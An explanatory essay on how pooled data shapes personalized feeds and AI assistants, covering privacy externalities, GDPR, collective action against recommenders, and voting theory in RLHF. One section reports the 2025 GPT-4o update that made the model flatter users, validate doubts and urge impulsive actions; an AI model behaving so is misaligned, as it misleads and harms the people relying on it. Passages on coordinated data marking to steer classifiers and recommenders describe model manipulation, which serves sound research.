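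Economists once worried mainly that people would share too little data, since they don't receive the benefits their sharing creates for others. Choi and colleagues accept that this can happen. When the benefits to others are larger than the harms, people who are cautious about their privacy may withhold data that would have been useful to everyone. Externalities can therefore justify more pooling as well as less.

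But people who benefit from the pool have a reason to agree to it, which doesn't mean they have agreed. A stranger who repaints someone's fence should have asked first, even if the work is good. The benefits are also uneven. Kowald found larger prediction errors for people with less popular tastes, so someone who shares little and has unusual interests may gain much less than a newcomer who likes French rap. At most, the benefit justifies including people in the pool by default while giving them a real way to refuse its predictions.

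### How much leaving achieves

Anyone who dislikes a platform's terms can close their account, and they then no longer have a feed for other people's data to influence. The platform may still be able to infer things about them, but it can no longer use those inferences to choose what they see there.

Other people also affect how much a person loses by leaving a platform. If Ana's cycling club announces its rides only on the platform, she loses the announcements when she closes her account. She might persuade the club to send emails, but she can't take the other members with her. Someone who stays because all their friends are there has accepted the terms in a weaker sense than someone who could switch without losing anything.

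The model by Choi and colleagues adds a less obvious cost. In it, people who stay out of a service can still lose privacy, because the company draws conclusions about them from its users' data. The most that a person will pay to use the service is

what the service is worth to them − their net privacy cost as a user + their privacy cost as a non-user

Suppose Ana values the service at 5 and the privacy she would lose by using it at 2. If staying out protected her completely, she would pay at most 3. If she would lose privacy worth 1.5 to her even by staying out, she would pay up to 4.5, because joining would take only another 0.5. The company therefore profits when outsiders have less privacy, and it also has no reason to count the harm it does to them.

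Someone who leaves a platform no longer sees its feed, but the platform may still be able to infer things about them, though probably less accurately over time. Bagrow and colleagues' 95% figure depends on friends posting as they did before, and a friend who can no longer talk to Ana on the platform may start writing about other things. Ana also changes, and Bagrow and colleagues found that friends' posts contain less long-term information about a person than the person's own posts do. Their study cannot show how quickly the predictions would go out of date, because none of the 927 users left during it.

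### What European data protection law lets a person demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over their personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes information they didn't provide themselves. If a platform labels Ana as a cyclist because of what strangers did, the label is still information about her. So is her phone number in a friend's contact list, even if she has never had an account. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017, in a case about an accountancy exam, that opinions and assessments about a person can also be personal data.

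The law therefore partly solves the problem in premise 3. It gives Ana some say over what a company concludes about her from other people's disclosures, but it doesn't let her decide what they disclose. Each of her rights is limited where the data belong to someone else.

| What Ana can ask for | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|
| A copy of her data, including the labels the platform has given her | The records of the people whose behaviour produced those labels |
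| Correction of inaccurate data about her | Changes to other people's accurate data |
| Deletion of her data, under certain conditions | Other people's ratings |
| Her data in a form she can take to another service | Inferences, because this right covers only data she provided |
| An end to the use of her data, if she withdraws consent or successfully objects | The use of other people's data |

The right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so Ana can learn that a platform has labelled her a jazz listener, but not whose listening led to the label. Even if she has all her ratings deleted, song C's vector will hardly move and will still affect everyone's recommendations. EU data protection authorities said in 2024 that they would assess case by case whether a trained model itself contains personal data. An item vector that reflects 10,000 people's ratings does not obviously relate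 to any one of them.

The right to object comes closest to giving Ana a say over predictions themselves. Companies do not always need consent under the GDPR. They can also rely on other legal grounds, such as a contract with the user or their own "legitimate interests". If a platform profiles Ana on the ground of its legitimate interests, she can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it uses her data for direct marketing, it must stop in any case. But this right does not apply if the platform's legal ground is its contract with her. A separate right protects people from fully automated decisions, but only from those with legal or similarly serious effects, which the order of posts in a feed will rarely have. (The Digital Services Act's option of a feed without profiling avoids some of these difficulties on the largest platforms.)

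All of these rights depend on how broadly the law defines personal data. The European Commission proposed a narrower definition in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The EU's data protection authorities strongly opposed it in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the privacy group noyb. In October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a position that would keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council will now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission.

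The Commission also wants to let companies refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The authorities replied that the test should be whether the person intends abuse. The wording could also affect research. Vombatkere and colleagues' study of TikTok, for example, depended on records that people had requested in order to donate them.

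Neither version of the law would protect Ana from what Marc's data reveal about her. She can have the platform delete everything she gave it, but if Marc leaves his data there, the platform can still work out 90% of what it wanted to know about her. She has no right to have his record deleted, and he would object if she did, since it is his record and he is content with the price he accepted for it. The GDPR lets each of them decide about their own data, but gives neither a say in what the two sets of data reveal together.

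## Whether groups and common rules can restore control

A model trained on millions of people hardly changes if Ana alone changes her ratings. But a few hundred people who agree to make the same change can have an influence far out of proportion to their number. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic collective action" for a group of users coordinating their behaviour to alter what a learning system does.

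### How a small group can move a large model

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups that try to influence a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. In their main strategy, members add the same unusual mark to their items and give all of those items the same label. They succeed if the trained model then gives that label to any item with the mark. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the guarantee. For a model that fits its training data perfectly, it simplifies to

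success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. Δ measures how much more strongly the ordinary data point to some other label, from 0 to 1. If Δ is 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| How common the mark already is | Group's share of the data | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95% |
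| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | None |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | None |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 95% |

The group competes only with other data that carry its mark. If the mark is rare, the group has little competition, however many people use the platform. A group without a guarantee may still succeed, since the formula gives only a minimum.

The researchers tested the idea on nearly 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform, using a language model that predicts each person's skills. The simulated group inserted a small dash after every 20 words and changed the label. It reliably controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training resumes. Groups that could change only the text needed about 10% of the resumes in the target category, and even then did not consistently control the model's first choice.

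Real groups also have to recruit people and keep them coordinated. Hardt and colleagues point out that people who stay out may still get much of the benefit. If joining carries a burden of c and outsiders get a fraction γ of what members get, joining is worthwhile only when success exceeds c / (1 − γ). With a burden of 0.2 and outsiders getting three quarters of the benefit, a self-interested person would join only if success exceeded 0.8.

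A group's error rate can matter more than its size. In Karan and colleagues' resume experiments, a group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with twice as much data and a 40% error rate.

### Fans who add one song to their playlists

The test whose setting is closest to a personalized feed involves music recommendations. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether fans could get a new song recommended by adding it to their existing playlists. They took a published version of the model that Deezer uses to continue playlists and trained it on a million playlists by US Spotify users. They treated a random sample of these users as the fans, adding the song to one playlist for each and changing nothing else.

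The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the fans' success depended on where they put the new song. One strategy was to place it directly after the rarest song in the playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the dataset appear only once, so a single placement can be the model's only evidence of what follows such a track. For larger groups, a more suitable strategy was to place the new song just before a popular one, so that many fans strengthened the same association.

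The researchers measured amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists that the fans changed.

| Share of playlists changed | Amplification with random placement | Amplification after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 |

Amplification peaked at 25, when the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. According to the paper's summary, groups with less than 0.01% of the data can achieve this, but in the results section the peak is at 0.025%, or about 250 playlists. Both groups are tiny, but the gain is also small in absolute terms, because an amplification of 25 at 0.025% means the model recommends the song for about one playlist in 160.

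Fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from public information. Using play counts collected from Spotify's website, a group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with complete information.

Other songs were largely unaffected. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced one the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of cases. The losses were spread across songs at all popularity levels, and the fans' own recommendations did not get worse.

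This simulation shows that the model can be moved, but it doesn't show that a fan club could do it on a live service. Real fans of one artist probably have more similar playlists than a random sample of users, and they would have to follow the instructions. A company could also change its model or look for the pattern. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner concede that a famous artist, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method and worsen inequality between artists.

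Protecting individuals' privacy may also weaken a group's ability to influence a platform. *Crowding Out the Noise*, by Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), examines training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model and adds random noise. This made collective action harder in both their theory and their experiments, because it limits each member's contribution along with everyone else's. A person who wants the platform to learn little about her and a group that wants to steer the platform may therefore need opposite things from training.

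### Withdrawing data

A group can also stop supplying data. This takes many more people, because if 0.01% of users withdraw, the model still has data from the other 99.99%.

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated users who delete their data to put pressure on a company. Unlike people in a boycott, people in a data strike can keep using the service as guests, without a history. This makes a strike easier to join for someone who depends on the service or cannot afford an alternative.

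Moderate-sized strikes reduced the recommender's accuracy to that of the best systems in 1999. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a simulation in which a strike by 30% of users halved a film recommender's accuracy. When Quartz published *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*, 30% of Netflix's subscribers was about 55 million.

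Vincent and colleagues cite surveys in which 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had at some point boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. These surveys do not show that a strike could reach 30%, because those people acted on many different causes and at different times. A strike would need them all to act against one company at once.

The strike also hurts the strikers, who no longer get personalized recommendations. People who keep contributing get worse recommendations because the model has less data to learn from.

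A strike also gives its members leverage, but it does not itself give them the feed they want. They still depend on the company to make concessions, and a simulation run outside the company cannot show how much accuracy it would have to lose before it agreed to make them.

### Changing the feeds of people who never joined

A successful strike worsens other people's recommendations as a side effect, whereas changing them was the goal of the playlist experiment. The researchers counted the campaign as successful when the model recommended the song for playlists outside the group. Those listeners had not agreed to hear more of this artist, and they could not know why the song appeared.

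The fans could answer that people have always recommended music to strangers, and that listeners can skip a song they dislike. The existing system is not neutral either. In the data that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used, 80% of recommendations went to 10% of artists. If pooled behaviour already favours famous musicians, a few hundred fans of an unknown one may make the outcome fairer.

This is a good defence of one small campaign for an obscure song, but a weaker defence of the method in general, because any group can compete for the places in a list of ten songs. Treating the artist fairly also does not necessarily give the listener control. The fans gain some influence over the model, but the listener's feed now depends on one more group she did not choose.

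### What happens when groups compete

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the resume experiment with two groups. Some groups that succeeded almost every time on their own succeeded only about 25% of the time when another group was active. Groups conflicted when they used the same mark to promote different labels. Two groups with different aims conflicted even when they used different marks, because the software that prepared the text treated the two unfamiliar characters as identical, which neither group could have discovered by reading the other's instructions.

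The researchers also tested groups of 10 to 50 people on film ratings. Two groups that each promoted their own films helped each other, and so did two groups that each demoted films. A group of promoters and a group of demoters hindered each other, even though the researchers had chosen groups with very different tastes.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory of collective action by several groups. Groups that attach the same label to the same mark can pool their strength. Groups that work on unrelated marks can rely only on their own members. If groups of equal size attach different labels to the same mark, they destroy each other's guarantees of success. Removing an association is also harder than creating one, because a group can choose a rare mark for a new association but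 has to outweigh everyone whose data support an old one.

Suppose a video platform learns from its users' labels which cycling videos to show to beginners. A group of 600 city cyclists put the tag "rush hour" on their videos and label them suitable for beginners, because they want more people to ride to work. A group of 200 safety campaigners use the same tag and label their videos unsuitable, because they think beginners will get hurt. Ten people outside both groups also use the tag and label their videos unsuitable.

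A model that follows the majority label counts 600 against 210 and shows the tagged videos to beginners. If the campaigners recruit another 400 people, the count becomes 600 against 610, and the model stops showing beginners any of these videos, even though the videos have not changed and nobody has asked the beginners.

When groups conflict, the larger one has a claim to prevail if its size reflects how many people care, but its size may only reflect better recruiting. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), offers two ways to score the overall result. One averages the groups' success, weighted by size, and the other uses the success of the least successful group.

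Suppose the platform could also compromise by showing beginners only the half of the videos that was filmed on quieter streets, so that each group gets half of what it wants.

| Outcome | 600 cyclists' success | 200 campaigners' success | Average weighted by size | Least successful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show all the videos | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Show half of them | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
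| Show none | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0% |

Showing everything has the highest weighted average, while the compromise does best on the other score. Neither score includes the beginners, who may get hurt or may miss the encouragement they needed. They have the strongest claim, since it is their feed and their safety. A good rule would at least require asking them, and would give evidence about accidents more weight than the size of either campaign.

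### Four ways to make the decision openly

Coordinated behaviour leaves such conflicts to whoever organizes best. Several institutions could settle them more openly.

| Approach | Who decides | Who is bound | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds that users build and choose | The builder, then each person who picks the feed | People who use the feed, until they leave | Tens of thousands of daily users, but only small trials |
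| Ranking by agreement across groups | Designers choose the formula, and users supply ratings | Everyone who sees the ranking | Long use for notes on X, little for whole feeds |
| Data trusts and unions | Trustees or members | Members, although outsiders feel the effects | Mostly theory and simulated strikes |
| Design duties for platforms | Legislators, regulators and companies | Companies, and through them all their users | Few long experiments |

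*Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre on technology policy, describes two tools that let users build their own feeds on Bluesky. SkyFeed offers six ways to order posts and can filter them by patterns in the text. Graze lets people share their feeds in a public marketplace and include sponsored posts. If a feed has too many sponsored posts, subscribers can drop it without leaving Bluesky.

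This right to leave is the approach's main strength. In the dispute over cycling videos, each group could run its own feed, and beginners could choose one or neither. Tens of thousands of people use feeds such as For You and MySky, but that doesn't show that they get more of what they want. Subscribers also depend on the builder's choices, and a feed such as For You still consists of what similar strangers liked. Someone who can't find a suitable feed has to make one, which takes effort, as Bonsai's testers found.

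**Ranking by agreement.** Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, favours notes that people with different views rate as helpful. Its basic method is a form of matrix factorization. Leaving out the terms for generous raters and for the overall average, it predicts each rating as

rating = h + v × s

where h is the note's general helpfulness, v the rater's viewpoint and s the note's slant. The system learns all three from the ratings and uses h to decide whether to show the note. Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1.

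| | Helpful votes from the 80 | Helpful votes from the 20 | Share of all votes | h | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.7 | 0 |

A simple majority vote favours A, but the formula favours B. The larger camp cannot raise A's score by recruiting more of its own supporters, since their votes would only be further evidence of the note's slant. Members could still try to disguise their viewpoint by rating other notes against their real opinions.

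Rewarding agreement between opponents suits notes about disputed facts, where such agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but it suits hobbies less well. If rural cyclists loved Ana's route maps and city cyclists had no use for them, the maps would score badly even though nobody objected to them. Designers therefore have to decide when agreement should count.

Some platforms apply the idea to whole feeds. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the non-profit network Sparkable promotes posts that appeal to users who have disagreed before, and the video platform Dailymotion announced a feed in 2023 that includes different opinions on subjects a viewer likes. Its commentary presents these designs as promising but does not measure their effects on users.

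People could also authorize a data trust or union to manage their data or bargain over it collectively. A union might organize strikes, while the trustees of a data trust would decide which uses to allow. Both are small-scale versions of the democratic governance that Viljoen proposes for data in general.

Such a trust could help Ana and Marc, the two similar cyclists. Together they lost privacy worth 3.5 to them while the platform gained only 2, so a trust acting for both would refuse the sale. Marc might still leave and sell, because he cares little about his own privacy and the platform would pay him up to 1.9 for his data. But his data also reveal most of what the platform wants to know about Ana, so keeping them private is worth 2.7 to her. She could pay him 2 to stay in the trust, and both would be better off than if he sold.

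The arrangement is efficient, but Ana now has to pay to keep a company from learning about her. It also fails if the platform finds another cyclist just like her who isn't a member. A trust that includes everyone who resembles her would solve that problem, but many of those people would be in Marc's position and might not want to join. Forcing them to join would protect Ana by taking away a choice they now have.

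Legislators can set design rules that apply to whole platforms, no matter who joins a group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Better Feeds*, published in March 2025, calls for transparency about ranking, meaningful choices, protective defaults and publicly audited assessments of long-term effects. Defaults matter because many people keep them, as most participants in the X experiment had probably done.

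To measure long-term effects, the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends keeping some users on the old version of a feed for a year or more. Most platforms don't run such tests for longer than a quarter. A change that reduces annoying notifications, for example, may lower use at first and raise satisfaction months later, so it would look like a failure in a short test. If both groups' behaviour trains the same model, the untreated group is not the pure baseline the commentary calls it.

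Minnesota has tried to require disclosure by law. It passed its transparency law for social media in 2024, according to the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, sued on 30 June 2025, as Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) records. The association wants to halt the part of the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act that makes companies disclose certain information. It argues that the law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech", in the words that MLex's *Litigation over the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* quotes, and that it therefore violates the First Amendment. The existence of the law is thus no proof that companies have had to comply with it. (NetChoice has also challenged a separate Minnesota law on mental health warnings, which was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, as Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported.)

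Disclosure could show legislators, researchers and users what a platform rewards, which they would need to know before arguing that it should reward something else, but it would not by itself change anyone's feed. A rule that changed the ranking would, and it would apply even to people who liked the old one. If Minnesota required every feed to show fewer arguments, Ana might finally see her route maps, but a neighbour who enjoys the helmet debate would lose posts he wanted.

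Ana can't have such a rule written for her alone. Her wishes count only alongside her neighbour's, as they would in a trust, a shared feed or a campaign. Each of these approaches therefore replaces the question of how much control she has with the question of how to combine people's wishes when they conflict, which voting theory studies.

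## The same problem in AI assistants trained on many people's preferences

Voting theory also applies to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because their developers train them on the combined preferences of many people. When Ana asks an assistant how to prepare for her first long ride, the length, tone and content of its reply depend partly on which answers strangers preferred during training, and she has never seen those answers.

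### From many comparisons to one score

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, while keeping its outputs close to those of the original language model.

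Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Nothing in the formula depends on who is choosing. Suppose 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. The best fit is the gap for which the formula gives 60%:

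r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This gap fits a person who picks A six times out of ten, but nobody in the group is like that. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical" user.

A gap of 0.41 looks modest, but training can magnify it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula, in which the assistant's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(kr). Here r is the answer's score and k is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the results are:

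| Strength of training (k) | How often the assistant gives A | How often it gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

With weak training, the assistant reproduces the population's split between A and B, but it doesn't match the answers to the people who want them. With strong training, almost everyone gets A, including the 40% who always choose B. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0.

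Whether giving everyone A is a good outcome depends on how much people care, which the comparisons don't record. Suppose that getting A instead of B is worth 1 to each person in the majority and costs each person in the minority 5. The average effect is then

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

If A made each person in the minority worse off by only 0.5, the average effect would be +0.4. Both populations would make the same choices, so the developer could not tell them apart even with millions of comparisons.

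### What the reward model does with hidden differences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company builds an assistant to help high-school students apply to college and asks users which answers they prefer. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but greatly harms students who need the grant to afford college.

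The researchers prove that a reward model in such cases ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to the other answers. In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate one point from each voter for every candidate that voter ranks lower. The researchers assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

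Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average welfare rank answers the same way if people's departures from the average opinion are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if a mild further condition holds. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not, because a few people care about the grant enormously and the rest hardly at all.

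The researchers show that the reward model can rank some answers wrongly even when, in every pair, most people prefer the answer with higher average welfare. They also prove that if a method always gives the same output for the same anonymous comparisons, it can't always recover the ranking by average welfare, however much data it has.

Giving strong preferences more weight would help the low-income students, but it would also give fanatics more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The Borda count tends to underweight such preferences, which is an advantage in some settings.

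### Choosing the voting rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose deliberately how to combine people's preferences. To show how much this choice matters, they give an example in which 23 people rank three options, which could be answers to the same question.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
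|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

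A reward model trained on these people's comparisons would therefore put C first, although only six of the 23 like it best. There is a case for this, because only four people put C last, compared with eight for B and 11 for A. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers nearly everyone finds acceptable, and that critics think it rewards blandness.

No rule for combining preferences avoids such problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet these three conditions: it turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Developers therefore have to decide which condition to relax.

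The Borda count violates the condition about pairs, which matters a lot for text because a language model can easily write the same answer in several ways. Suppose the developer adds B2 to the 60/40 example, where B2 is a clumsier version of B that everyone likes less than B.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to B2 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
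| B2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. So what the assistant learns can depend on which paraphrases the developer happened to include. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the training method that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. This solves the problem, but the developer has to decide when two answers count as similar.

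Raters can also gain from misreporting their opinions. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, a person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and two others rate it 6. If she rates it honestly, the average is 5. If she gives it a 0, the average is 4, which is closer to her real opinion. If the developer used the median, the result would be 6 in both cases, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. The Borda count can also reward misreporting, and coordinated groups could exploit this.

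Conitzer and colleagues propose two ways to make the decision explicit. A jury could rank the answers to each question, and the developer could combine the rankings by a published rule before training the reward model. Or the developer could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine its predictions for a representative sample of everyone the assistant affects. The second approach could give low-income students their proper weight even if few of them had rated any answers. But like existing pooled systems, it would predict people's preferences from the ratings of others like them.

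### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average welfare a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 4 means average welfare may be only a quarter of the best achievable.

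In this model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. A number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the one they value more 99% of the time. Someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so only 62% of the time.

An example based on their proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β at 5, the special answer wins about half of its comparisons:

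0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50%

The other answers also split evenly against each other, so every comparison comes out 50–50. But the special answer has an average value of 0.20, while each of the others has an average of only 0.08. A method with only one comparison per person cannot identify the special answer. If there are many answers, it will probably pick an ordinary one and lose 60% of the possible welfare.

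The researchers' general results assume unlimited comparisons. The lower limit for all methods is

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| Training method | Worst-case distortion | With β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many possible answers | At least D | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Exactly D | 2.53 |
| RLHF, if the assistant may depart freely from the original model | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.53 and 6.42 |
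| RLHF, if the assistant must stay close to the original model | Can grow exponentially with β | No general upper limit given |

As β grows, D approaches β/2, while the distortion of RLHF in the third row is at least about β. The last row is closest to practice, since developers keep assistants close to the original model. The large losses there occur when the answers people compared differ from the answers the assistant is likely to give. Fitting the common comparisons well makes the reward model less accurate on the rare ones, and the assistant may have to choose between answers that people rarely compared. If the developer doesn't select the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion can be unlimited.

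Nash learning trains the assistant so that its answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted version of the assistant. It doesn't give answers individual scores. For the 23 people, the assistant gives B seven times out of 11, A three times, and C, the answer the reward model scores highest, once.

However, Nash learning doesn't help in the 60/40 example. A majority prefers A to B, so without a requirement to stay close to the original model, the assistant would always give A, and the average effect would still be −1.4. The guarantee doesn't cover this example because each person in it always picks the same answer, which makes both β and D infinite.

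These worst cases show that more of the same data can't always solve the problem, but not how much welfare is lost with real assistants. Different data might solve it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population and their proportions. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

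### What happened to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards flattery because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not attribute the problem to the buttons alone.

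Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. A small number of people tried it in a test and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

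At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new default reached people who had never pressed either button, including those who would have pressed thumbs-down. They could use the "custom instructions" setting to ask for less flattery, but they could not keep the old version while others used the new one. OpenAI's remedy also applied to everyone, and the company acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference".

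The 60/40 example describes a conflict between different people, but this case also involved conflicts within the same person. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Counting everyone's thumbs-up in exactly the right proportion would not have fixed that, because the votes would still have measured immediate reactions.

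### Giving each person their own weights

If people want different answers, a developer could give each of them a separate reward model, but few people would supply enough comparisons to train one. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead calculate personal scores from a shared set of features:

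personal score = w · φ

Here φ is a list of numbers that a shared model assigns to the answer, and w is a list of weights for one person. Matrix factorization has the same structure, with a film in place of the answer, and both papers draw on that work. Everyone's comparisons determine how the shared model calculates φ, while a new user's comparisons determine only w.

Suppose the shared model has learned two features, detail and brevity. Answer A scores (0.9, 0.2) and answer B scores (0.3, 0.7).

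| | Weights | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Ana | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Marc gets A and Ana gets B. If everyone were like Marc or Ana, the loss of 1.4 would disappear, because nobody would have to accept the majority's answer.

Bose and colleagues tested how often LoRe correctly predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for new users.

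| Dataset | Comparisons from each new user | One reward model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, rated by paid workers | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, conversations rated by people from 75 countries | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The high scores on PersonalLLM are weak evidence about real people, because the simulated users there are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, so their tastes have exactly the structure that LoRe assumes. On the two datasets that come from real people, LoRe's advantage was small for the Reddit summaries and larger for PRISM, where it still made the wrong prediction 29% of the time.

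Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether people prefer the personalized answers. They asked 28 volunteers to choose between two answers to each of 30 questions, and used the first 15 choices to estimate each person's weights. For the other 15 questions, one answer was GPT-4o's usual reply and the other was a version personalized with those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%) and the usual reply about a third of the time.

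### Which limits of collaborative filtering return

PRISM participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). With so little data, personalization can make predictions worse. In the PRISM test by Bose and colleagues, an older personalized method called PAL was right 70.8% of the time for people in its training data but only 59.0% of the time for new users. A single reward model for everyone was right 61.0% of the time.

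A person has to provide less data when the questions are well chosen. Shenfeld and colleagues' system picks each comparison to reduce its uncertainty about the person as much as possible. It needed 15 answers to match what randomly chosen comparisons achieved with more than 40. Music services can't easily do this, because every test song takes up a listener's time, whereas an assistant can ask a few questions at the start.

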